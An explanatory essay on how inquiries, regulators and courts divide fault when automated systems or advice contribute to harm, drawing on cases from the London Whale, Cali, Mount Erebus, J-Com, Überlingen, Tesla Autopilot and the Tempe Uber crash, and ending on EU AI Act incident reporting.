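The task force also found out how the model had passed its review. According to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, staff had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. On 23 January, the trader who supervised the modeller told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

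The JPMorgan case differs from the Midway overrun, where the pilots had no part in choosing the assumptions their landing computer used. People in the office that took the risks also developed the model that measured those risks, and they had reason to want a low figure. An investigator can't simply describe them as users who were misled by the model's output.

### The bank's account and the Senate's

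JPMorgan's task force did not put most of the blame on the spreadsheet. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems "poor". IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, the head of the task force, attributing the losses to several risk-management failures, including how the bank had approved and introduced the model. According to the finance magazine CFO, the task force also criticised the people who should have challenged the traders. The office's risk committee seldom met, some risk managers did not feel independent enough to object, and a new chief risk officer was still learning the job as the traders built up their positions.

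The task force was gentler with the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed to the task force's statement that its views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The task force was made up of the bank's own managers, who were poorly placed to judge the man who ran the bank. The board did hold him accountable to some extent. It wrote in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, that he bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures, and it cut his pay from $23 million to $11.5 million. The bank also replaced the office's senior managers and recovered pay from those most closely involved. It acknowledged in a footnote that regulators and others might take a different view of the facts.

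The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported two months later, agreed that the model was flawed but put more weight on how managers had used it. In the first four months of 2012, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The subcommittee concluded that the bank had responded by raising limits, disputing the measures and changing the model, when it should have cut the positions. It also accused the office of hiding losses by overvaluing its holdings, and the bank of misinforming investors and its regulator.

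The two inquiries agreed about the spreadsheet but differed over how much blame the managers deserved. The task force called the bank's checks on the model inadequate, while the Senate investigators said the bank had looked for ways around its own warnings.

The evidence from the other limits favours the Senate's emphasis. With a correct model, the office would probably have stayed above its VaR limit, but its managers were already ignoring other measures that showed too much risk, so one more breach might have changed nothing. But the office's risk had also pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit in January, which alerted executives outside the office, and an accurate model might have kept their attention on the problem. The faulty figure probably didn't cause the traders' strategy, but it may have helped the strategy continue for longer.

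### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report that stressed one large automated sale. An asset manager had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The manager set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other firms' programs rapidly bought contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

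In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with using software to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. These gave the false impression that many people wanted to sell. The authorities alleged that the orders had contributed to the 2010 flash crash, but not that they were the only cause. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

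The two accounts are compatible, since Sarao's false orders could have weakened the market before the large sale reached it. He had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, so they were not enough alone to cause one, though they may still have contributed.

The asset manager's staff chose the algorithm's settings in advance, and it then sold without needing approval for each trade, so hardly any of this was advice. Investigators had to examine why someone chose a rule that sold regardless of price, and how the programs affected one another.

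### Punishing firms and punishing people

Knight paid the SEC $12 million, and JPMorgan paid American and British regulators about $920 million in September 2013. Prosecutors charged individuals with deception in two of the four cases. They charged Sarao, and they charged two former JPMorgan traders with hiding losses but later dropped the charges against the traders. They did not charge anyone for trusting a wrong figure or dismissing a correct warning.

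The FCA's calculation of Citigroup's fine shows that such penalties can bear little relation to the harm. The FCA started with the £480.8 million in revenue that the desks using the order system had earned since May 2013. It chose that date because the New York desk had received its hard block then. It took 15% of the revenue, reduced the result by 45% for cooperation and other factors, and gave a further 30% discount for early settlement, which left £27.8 million. The amount therefore depended heavily on how long the London desk had gone without the block. The FCA listed the $48 million loss, which fell on Citigroup itself, among the factors suggesting a less serious breach.

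Pursuing the firm is useful because the firm can change the system. Within eleven days of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block for baskets and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Both changes help protect against other traders typing a number in the wrong box, which disciplining one person would not do.

A regulator looking for a breach by the firm has less need to find out why an employee acted as they did. Neither British regulator published the trader's explanation for clicking "OK" beneath a figure of $196 billion. Settlements also leave claims about causation untested. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's, so no court had to decide whether reading the 97 emails would have prevented Knight's loss.

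## How courts and juries divide fault

A civil court often has to decide how much of a loss came from the trader and how much from what the screen showed, because somebody must bear the loss. A regulator can fine a bank without deciding this. Under comparative fault, the court gives each party a percentage of the fault and divides the compensation to match.

The shares of fault have to add up to 100% because the loss is a fixed sum. If they came to 90%, nobody would be responsible for a tenth of the loss, and at 120% the injured person would collect more than they lost.

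The counterfactual test can't supply these shares, and neither can Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. Suppose a pilot's mistake and an error in a chart were both necessary for a crash. The test treats the two alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a 50/50 split to an 80/20 one. Only a party that helped cause the crash can receive a share, and courts mostly set the size of that share by comparing how far each party fell short of its duty.

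### Cali: 75%, 17% and 8%

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain on its way to Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The pilots had accepted a quicker approach and had too little time to prepare for it. The captain then entered a one-letter code in the flight computer, believing it stood for Cali. According to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash*, most South American charts used the same letter for Cali and for Bogotá, 132 miles in the opposite direction, but most computer databases gave the two cities different codes. In the flight computer, the letter stood for Bogotá, so the computer turned the aircraft towards the mountain.

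Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, listed four probable causes in its *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), all of them failings by the crew. The pilots planned the approach badly and used the automation poorly, carried on despite many signs that they should stop, lost track of where they were, and failed to return to basic radio navigation when the navigation computer confused them. The report lists problems with the computer only among the contributing factors. The computer removed intermediate points from the display when the pilots chose a direct route, and its names for navigation points differed from those on the charts.

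American paid about $300 million to victims and families, according to FlightGlobal, and sued two suppliers to recover part of it. In 2000 a federal jury in Miami assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and 8% to Honeywell, which made the flight computer. CBS News' *Jury: Crash Mostly Airline's Fault* reports that the jury also found both suppliers had produced a defective product. If the jury's split were applied to the whole $300 million, American would bear $225 million, Jeppesen $51 million and Honeywell $24 million.

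The jury and the investigators both put the most weight on American's side. But the 75% is the airline's share, and it doesn't separate the pilots' mistakes from any failings by the company, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. The accident report helps a little here, since its findings, which the FAA has published, include that American gave its crews adequate information about the hazards of flying in South America. The verdict also doesn't show why Jeppesen's share was about twice Honeywell's.

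An appeals court had already ruled that a jury should decide who was at fault. In a lawsuit by one victim's family, a judge had found the crew guilty of wilful misconduct and left the jury to decide only the damages. The appeals court overturned the resulting $565,000 award, as CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned* reports.

### J-Com: 30% of what?

Judges in Tokyo gave reasons for their percentages. On the morning of 8 December 2005, an employee of the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share in J-Com for ¥610,000 and instead offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J-Com had issued only 14,500. The screen showed the warning "Beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice to dismiss it. The order went through just before 9.28. Senzu (2013), in *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, gives the court's timeline of what followed:

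- 9.29: Mizuho tries to cancel the order, but a fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's system prevents it. The exchange's staff have already noticed that something is wrong.
- 9.31: Sales exceed the number of J-Com shares that exist.
- 9.33: Sales reach three times that number.
- 9.35: Mizuho begins buying the shares itself, which uses up the rest of the order.
- 9.36: The exchange learns from Mizuho that the cancellation has failed.

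Mizuho sued for about ¥41.5 billion. Its contract made the exchange liable only for deliberate acts or gross negligence. The lawyer Matsushima (2013), in *みずほ証券株式会社 vs 株式会社東京証券取引所*, explains how the Tokyo High Court applied that clause. The software fault had stayed hidden for more than five years and appeared only when several conditions coincided. Experts disagreed about whether it had been easy to find, and the judges were wary of hindsight, so the court did not treat the fault as gross negligence. But it did find gross negligence in the exchange's failure to suspend trading by 9.35.

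The exchange therefore had to answer only for losses after 9.35, which came to about ¥15.02 billion. The court reduced this by 30% for Mizuho's own carelessness:

¥15.02 billion × 0.7 = ¥10.51 billion.

A further ¥200 million, reported in the Tokyo Stock Exchange Group's *訴訟の判決について* (2009), brought the judgment to ¥10.7 billion. The District Court reached that total in 2009, and the High Court upheld it in 2013. The Supreme Court then rejected both sides' appeals, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

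The well-known 30/70 split thus covers little more than a third of the ¥41.5 billion claim. The exchange paid about 26% of the total and Mizuho bore the rest, even though the exchange was 70% at fault for the part that was split.

Even within that part, the shares don't follow the order of events. Mizuho's typing error came first, and without it there would have been no loss. The District Court called Mizuho's negligence serious but the exchange's more serious, because the exchange ran one of the world's largest markets and its staff had seen the order without properly considering its possible effects.

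Mizuho argued, correctly, that the warning did not identify the actual mistake. At the time, the system warned about any offer to sell at ¥871,000 or less, so the correct order, at ¥610,000, would have triggered the same message, and the employee would have had to dismiss it too. The High Court still counted the dismissal against Mizuho, along with the employee's lack of knowledge, the absence of a limit based on the number of shares issued, and the absence of a second person to check. Rereading the order before dismissing any warning would probably have exposed the mistake, and the court was comparing carelessness, not judging how informative the message was.

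Legal scholars have criticised the split from both sides. Senzu thinks Mizuho's share should have been larger, and compares the firm to a householder who starts a fire through gross negligence and then complains that the firefighters were slow. Yanaga (2013), in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, doubts that the court should have made any reduction. He argues that nobody would reduce a hospital's liability for negligent treatment because the patient had caused the original injury by mistake. The two agree about the events but disagree about whether causing an emergency should count against someone when the party with a duty to contain it fails to do so.

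### Benavides v. Tesla: 67% and 33%

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

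According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million, based on its 33% of the fault. The punitive damages apply to Tesla alone, so the jury didn't divide them. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, almost twice the total loss.

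Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, urged the appeals court to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. If the court agrees, Tesla's share of the fault could fall to zero without any change in the account of how the crash happened.

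Tesla's share of the fault also affects the argument over punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit these damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A limit of three times Tesla's $42.6 million would reduce them sharply, to about $128 million, but a limit of three times the total loss would be $387 million and wouldn't reduce them.

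### Überlingen: one collision, three divisions

The Swiss criminal trial after the Überlingen collision did not assign percentages of fault. A court in Bülach tried eight employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, for negligent homicide. In September 2007 it gave three managers suspended one-year sentences, imposed a financial penalty on a fourth employee and acquitted the other four. Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012), in *The Überlingen Case*, note that nobody appealed.

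The managers had blamed the controllers, but the judge replied that none of them could excuse themselves "with the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster", according to the Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. A criminal court judges each defendant separately, so one person's guilt doesn't rule out anyone else's. Swissinfo reports that the court also found the collision could have been avoided if two controllers had been on duty.

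In Spain, relatives of 30 of the victims sued Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), which made the TCAS equipment. They argued, among other things, that the makers' pilot manual did not make it clear enough that pilots should obey TCAS over a controller. Three courts accepted this but divided the fault differently, as Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment, records:

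| Court | Air traffic control | Tu-154's pilots | Equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2010 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Appeal court, 2012 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The trial court attributed 40% of the responsibility to the pilots' error, then shifted half of that share to the makers of TCAS because their manual had contributed to the error. The appeal court cleared the pilots because they had good reason to trust a controller who seemed in control of the situation. It also held that TCAS was the last barrier and should have reversed its advisories, so the makers bore all the responsibility. The German investigators had found that the conditions for a reversal were not met.

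The Supreme Court agreed about the pilots but not about Skyguide, whose failings it called numerous and serious. It also rejected the finding that the makers were liable for the design, which left only defects in manufacture and in the manual as grounds for their liability. American regulators had prescribed the reversal logic, and the makers couldn't sell an improved version until the regulators approved one in April 2009. The court settled on 50% because TCAS and air traffic control were both supposed to prevent collisions, both had failed, and either could have prevented this one. The last reason is causal and applies equally to both, so it supports an equal split only when combined with the court's view that the two failures were similarly grave.

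The makers still didn't pay equal amounts. The court split each family's loss equally between them and applied the law of each company's home state. Skyguide was not a defendant, but Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, lets a court assign fault to a non-defendant, so ACSS's half fell by 50%. New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, does not allow this, so Honeywell's half was not reduced. For every $100 of loss, Honeywell owed $50 and ACSS $25, and the relatives would have to seek the remaining $25 elsewhere.

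### When a radiologist disagrees with AI

Experiments with mock juries can change the machine's advice and leave everything else about a case the same. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One left out AI. In the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design, and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from a company that sells such software, gives these results:

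| Share who held the radiologist liable | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

For the brain bleed, liability fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false.

The participants weren't necessarily inconsistent, even though the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in each version. If software also misses a bleed, that is some evidence that the bleed was hard to see. A flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again, though a weaker one if half the flags are false. The participants seem to have judged how far the radiologist fell short, much as the Tokyo courts judged the exchange.

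These results give doctors an incentive to follow positive advice even when they think it is wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag faces a risk of liability about 23 percentage points higher than one who misses the same bleed when the AI misses it too. Following a false flag can harm a patient, because someone having a stroke may need a clot-dissolving drug that doctors withhold if they think the brain is bleeding. Both of the experiment's cases involved a missed abnormality, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who deferred to a false alarm. If jurors are more lenient in that situation, the safest course for the doctor could be to agree with the software, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check it.

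Hospitals may be able to weaken the incentive. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, both before and after seeing the AI's result. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

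Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, so these effects may be larger or smaller at a trial. The percentages measure how many people would find the radiologist liable, whereas Tesla's 33% is a share of the fault.

### Are percentages more informative than ranked causes?

A percentage of fault seems more informative than a place on a list of factors. The Colombian report named the mismatch between charts and computer as a contributing factor without indicating whether it mattered a little or almost as much as the crew's mistakes. The Miami jury heard nine weeks of evidence and assigned the two suppliers a combined quarter of the fault, which suggests that it thought their failings were substantial. That information is useful to a company deciding how much to spend on preventing such failings.

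But the figures depend heavily on the judges and the rules they apply. The makers' share at Überlingen went from 20% to 100% to 50%, partly because the judges disagreed about what the equipment should have done and how much the last barrier's failure excused everyone else. Because shares must total 100%, a party's share can also change when a court adds or leaves out somebody else, even without new evidence about that party's conduct. Investigators can add a regulator or a manager to a list of causes without making the pilot's mistake look smaller, because the list has no fixed total.

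Ranked lists can also omit causal factors. *The American Airlines B757 Accident in Cali*, an analysis by Ladkin's research group, RVS, identified fundamental causal factors that the accident report mentioned but did not include in its list of causes. Readers can find those omissions by comparing the list with the rest of the report, but a jury provides no analysis to compare with its verdict.

A list of causes is more useful than a percentage of fault for understanding what the automated advice did, though the percentage is better for predicting who will pay. The two are easiest to confuse when a party's share is zero, which can be misread as a finding that its product played no part in the accident. In 1991 a jury put the full liability for a Northwest Airlines crash that had killed 156 people on the airline and none on the aircraft's maker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Faults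 Pilots in Northwest Crash*. The NTSB had blamed the pilots for not setting the wing flaps, but it had also listed as a contributing factor that the take-off warning system had no electrical power and so did not alert them.

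## Why inquiries into the same facts name different causes

Two official inquiries into the same crash can disagree about its cause. On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The government's chief inspector of air accidents attributed the crash to the captain's decisions. A royal commission then cleared the crew and blamed the airline.

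### The change of route

The Court of Appeal of New Zealand (1981), which later reviewed part of the commission's report, described how the flight's route had changed. The airline stored its Antarctic route in a computer in Auckland. From 1978 the route ended at a point in McMurdo Sound, a wide stretch of flat sea ice west of Mount Erebus. According to the airline's navigation staff, the point was there because someone had mistyped its longitude as 164°48' instead of 166°48'. Shortly before the flight, the staff changed the entry to 166°58'. They said they thought this would move the point by ten minutes of longitude, or about two miles. It moved about 27 miles, and the new route crossed the 12,450-foot mountain.

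The airline briefed the pilots on the old route, then gave them a flight plan with new coordinates, and nobody told them about the change. They typed the new coordinates into the aircraft's navigation computer. The computer's steering was automated action, but the route also served as advice because Captain Collins used it to judge where he could safely descend.

The pilot took the aircraft down to 1,500 feet, below the cloud, while the computer steered. Both inquiries agreed that the conditions produced a whiteout, in which a snow slope under cloud looks like flat ground stretching to the horizon.

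### Two findings

The chief inspector, Ron Chippindale, reported in May 1980 that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area with a poorly defined surface and horizon "when the crew was not certain of their position", followed by the failure to detect the rising ground. He also criticised the airline's briefing. According to NZHistory's *Erebus disaster*, he told reporters that by probable cause he meant "the last thing that made the accident inevitable". He thought the flight would have been safe if the captain had kept to the official minimum altitudes of 16,000 feet on the approach and 6,000 feet in a permitted area beyond the mountain.

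The judge Peter Mahon was the sole member of the royal commission. The New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981) lists ten factors and states that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. They include the captain's trust in the navigation system, the change of route, the failure to tell the crew about it, the captain's decision to descend, and the whiteout.

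The airline's lawyers asked Mahon to stop at listing the ten factors. He agreed that a list was enough for preventing accidents, but his terms of reference also required him to decide whether anyone had contributed to the crash by failing in a duty. He decided that only two of the factors were blameworthy: the captain had received no map showing the computer's track, and nobody had told the crew about the change. He named changing the track without telling the crew as the "dominant" cause, and found that no crew error had contributed.

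His reason for calling it dominant is weak. He wrote that it was the only factor that operated from before take-off until the impact, but the missing map and the captain's trust in the navigation system did too. His decision to clear the crew is easier to defend, even though the captain's descent is on his list of ten, because an action can be a cause without being a mistake.

### Where the inquiries parted

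The Court of Appeal said the main disagreement was whether the crew had been uncertain of their position. If the pilots doubted where they were, flying on at 1,500 feet was hard to excuse, and an inquiry could reasonably look no further for the cause. If they were sure but wrong, an inquiry would have to ask who had misled them, and that led to the airline.

Chippindale thought the two flight engineers had voiced mounting alarm on the cockpit voice recording, while Mahon thought neither had expressed any doubt to the pilots. Both men had trouble working out who had said what.

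Mahon also relied on evidence from the captain's wife and two daughters, who testified that the captain had plotted the route at home the night before, on an atlas and two maps. Mahon inferred that the captain had used a printout of the old route. After circling down through a gap in the cloud, the captain had switched the aircraft back to its computer track. Mahon argued that the captain would not have done this unless he thought he knew exactly where the track led.

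Mahon's case on this point is stronger. Near the end of the recording, the first officer told the captain that there was no high ground to the right, which would have been true in the middle of the Sound but was false where they were. Chippindale himself had suggested that the pilots might have believed they were west of the mountain. Shortly before impact, the captain said they would have to climb, which shows that he had become uneasy but not that he doubted which side of the mountain he was on.

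The crew's certainty about their position didn't excuse them from checking it, because routine checks exist to catch errors that nobody suspects. Mahon went too far in objecting that every precaution the critics suggested assumed the crew had doubts. The new longitude was printed on the flight plan, and the aircraft continuously displayed its position. The crew did check the navigation system twice on the way south and found it accurate. But those checks showed only that the aircraft was following its coordinates, much as the barcode scan at UCSF showed only that the tablets matched the order.

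The inquiries might have named different causes even if they had agreed on what the pilots believed. After Mahon reported, Chippindale still maintained that the captain had been wrong to descend below 6,000 feet. Mahon thought the official minimum altitudes were unrealistic because the airline's pilots commonly flew lower in clear weather and, in his view, its managers knew it.

### What the appeals decided

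Air New Zealand challenged Mahon's report in court but did not contest his finding about the cause. The airline objected to a passage accusing its witnesses of a "pre-determined plan of deception" and "an orchestrated litany of lies", and to his order that it pay $150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry. In December 1981 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that he had exceeded his powers and breached natural justice by making the accusation without giving those accused a fair chance to answer it. The court cancelled the costs order. The judges stressed that they could not rule on what had caused the crash, and that a commission's findings are only opinions.

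Mahon appealed to the Privy Council in London, which was then New Zealand's highest court, and lost in October 1983. NZPA's *Privy Council dismisses Mahon appeal* reports that the judges found no evidence of a plan to destroy documents. They also rejected his finding that the airline had deliberately chosen the point in McMurdo Sound. They accepted that he was entitled to disbelieve several of the airline's executive pilots about low flying, but not that he was entitled to treat their evidence as part of a conspiracy.

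None of this undermined Mahon's account of the cause. Whether the old route was a mistake or a choice, the airline had briefed the pilots on it and then changed it without telling them. The Privy Council praised Mahon's investigative work and wrote that the airline's "appalling blunders and deficiencies" had caused the 257 deaths. But nobody had asked it to review Mahon's finding on the cause, so no court has chosen between the two inquiries. According to LawLink (2020), the disputed phrases remain in the official report because the courts never formally set them aside.

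### The order of causes at Tempe

The dispute over the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is about how one statement ordered the causes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, then listed contributing factors involving Uber, Herzberg and the state of Arizona.

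Green, the expert witness who called the NTSB's use of "automation complacency" circular, also objects to this order. He thinks the NTSB put the operator first because her behaviour came closest in time to the collision. But Herzberg's walking into the road was just as close, and the NTSB listed it only as a contributing factor. The statement doesn't mention the car's software, although it too failed in the final seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB presentation quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

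The omission is hard to justify on causal grounds. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and braked more than four seconds before the impact. By Uber's account, then, the old software counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. The NTSB might reply that experimental software is expected to fail and that the operator was there to catch its failures, but that would make Uber's support for her more important. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

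Green would rank the parties by who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death, which puts Uber and Herzberg at the top. He excuses the operator because anyone would lose concentration after 72 uneventful circuits of the same route. He is less forgiving of Herzberg, although people crossing away from crosswalks are also a predictable hazard that a test programme could plan for.

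Green also claims that the operator's looking away made no difference, because many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg too. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. If Green is right, the operator should not come first among the causes. But Uber's failure to prevent complacency, which he calls a major cause, would then matter much less, because an alert driver would probably have hit Herzberg anyway. The case against Uber would rest mainly on its software.

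His objection to the order is therefore stronger than his alternative. Readers can also learn little from the order about what the NTSB wanted changed. In one recommendation, quoted in a reply from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2020), the NTSB called for new requirements on companies testing such vehicles.

### Why investigators stop in different places

Every cause has causes of its own, so an inquiry has to stop somewhere. Chippindale stopped at the last event that made the crash inevitable. Mahon went back to the "incompetent administrative airline procedures" that had allowed the mistake over the coordinates. The airline's board had produced no document about the Antarctic flights, but he didn't blame it because he thought no director could be expected to examine daily flight operations. He did fault the aviation regulator for two omissions, but a separate Public Service inquiry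 found that the regulator had committed no culpable act, according to *Appeal background*, a newspaper summary of the case.

A stopping rule can also shape what later investigators expect. Green discusses a widely quoted American statistic that human error was involved in 94% of road crashes. The regulator that published it explained that in these crashes the driver had the last chance to avoid the collision, and that the figure did not assign fault. An investigator who misses that explanation may begin the next inquiry by looking for the driver's mistake.

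Safety researchers sum up this problem as "what you look for is what you find". An investigator who thinks accidents happen when the last safeguard fails will study the final minutes, while one who thinks organisations produce accidents will ask for memos. Mahon asked for them and received only two documents about the airline's internal decisions and communications on the fatal flight. He treated the lack of records as evidence that the airline ran its flight operations badly. At Norfolk Island, by contrast, the ATSB collected too little information from the operator to judge whether the company had contributed to the accident.

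An inquiry's mandate also affects which causes it names. Mahon's report is unusually clear evidence of this because he described how he would have treated the same facts under a different mandate. If his only task had been prevention, he would have listed ten causes and stopped. Because he also had to identify failures of duty, he selected two of the ten and ranked one above all the others.

A decision looks worse once people know it ended badly. Mahon imagined that the cloud had parted for a moment, letting the crew see the mountain and climb away. He thought an inquiry into that incident would have put the airline on the defensive, and that people would have said little about unlawful descent or wrongly trusting the computer. He is probably right, but his example changes both the outcome and whether the crew are alive to explain themselves.

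Who takes part in an inquiry can affect its result as much as hindsight. At the royal commission, lawyers for the pilots' union, the dead crew and the passengers' families questioned the airline's staff and obtained facts that the airline had not told its own lawyers. According to NZHistory, Gordon Vette, an Air New Zealand captain, had begun his own investigation after hearing rumours of a pilot-error finding. Chippindale had received written submissions from the interested parties but had held no comparable public hearing where they could test one another's evidence.

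### Counting causes across many reports

Green cites a 2009 study by Holden, who examined 27 NTSB investigations and found that the cause was a person in 26 of them. Chris Johnson, who reviewed the Überlingen report, and C. M. Holloway of NASA reached a different picture by counting every cause and contributing factor in major aviation reports from 1996 onwards. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, summarise the results:

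| Type of factor | United States (26 reports) | Canada (27 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human error | 37% | 50% |
| Organisational | 48% | 22% |
| Equipment | 12% | 20% |
| Other | 3% | 8% |

These figures are consistent with Holden's. If a report names one pilot error and three management failures, the accident could count as caused by a person under Holden's method, while human error would make up 25% of the causes under Johnson and Holloway's.

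The difference between the countries may not come from how their investigators think. The Canadian reports covered more private pilots and small aircraft, which have fewer managers to criticise. The samples are also small, and a single complicated accident can add a dozen or more factors. In the totals, every factor counts equally, whether it is a minor gap in a manual or a decision to fly into a storm.

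The causes that analysts find in an accident report depend a lot on who reads it. *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, by Johnson and Holloway, compares two analysts' readings of Canadian reports, which don't separate causes from contributing factors, so each analyst had to do it. One found 53 causes and 35 contributing factors, while the other found 44 and 71. In some accidents, one identified a flaw in the aircraft's design and the other identified a management failure that led to the flaw. Both classed almost all management failures as contributing factors, and they admitted that they had been predisposed to see human error as the more obvious cause.

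They still concluded that it was wrong to say that inquiries always blame the operator, or that most stop once they find someone to blame. Their shipping study also supports this for the NTSB's probable causes. In 22 reports, the analysts classed only 11 of 39 and 9 of 38 probable causes as human error, so Tempe's order is not typical of all the NTSB's work.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near a machine absorb the blame when it fails. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, except that it protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes one of her main examples, the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors,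 the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and in the confusion they stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators blamed poor system design as well as insufficient training, but public accounts came to blame the pilots. After the Tempe crash, headlines first blamed Uber, then within days blamed the distracted operator.

Elish's argument concerns public and legal blame more than investigators' findings, and the two differed in the case of Air France 447. Official bodies don't always follow the pattern she describes. Mahon put the airline first among the causes, the NTSB put the regulator's helicopter route first after the Potomac collision, and British regulators fined Citigroup without accusing its trader of a breach. Elish worked from case studies, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

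An experiment also suggests that the public doesn't automatically blame the nearest person. Researchers including Doug Gillan, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, showed 164 people descriptions of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*, participants usually blamed the human when told that the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

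The opposite happened to the Tempe operator, who was monitoring an automated car. One likely reason is that the public saw video of her looking away from the road, which gave people a specific failing to blame. Similarly, mock jurors in the radiology experiment held the radiologist liable more often when the AI had found the abnormality.

If Gillan's result extends to automated advice, it is bad news for the people who receive that advice. They make the final decision, so the public is likely to see them as the operators, even when they had no practical way to check the advice.

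## When harm from AI advice must be reported

Investigators can't examine harm they never hear about. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a wrong diagnosis or a refused loan can look like an ordinary human decision, even to the person it harmed. Laws that require companies to report such harm use two kinds of trigger. A causal trigger applies when someone judges that the AI system probably helped cause the harm. A presence-based trigger applies whenever the system was in use at the time, whether or not it contributed.

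### The causal trigger in the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act uses a causal trigger. It applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must tell the national authorities about any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

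- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

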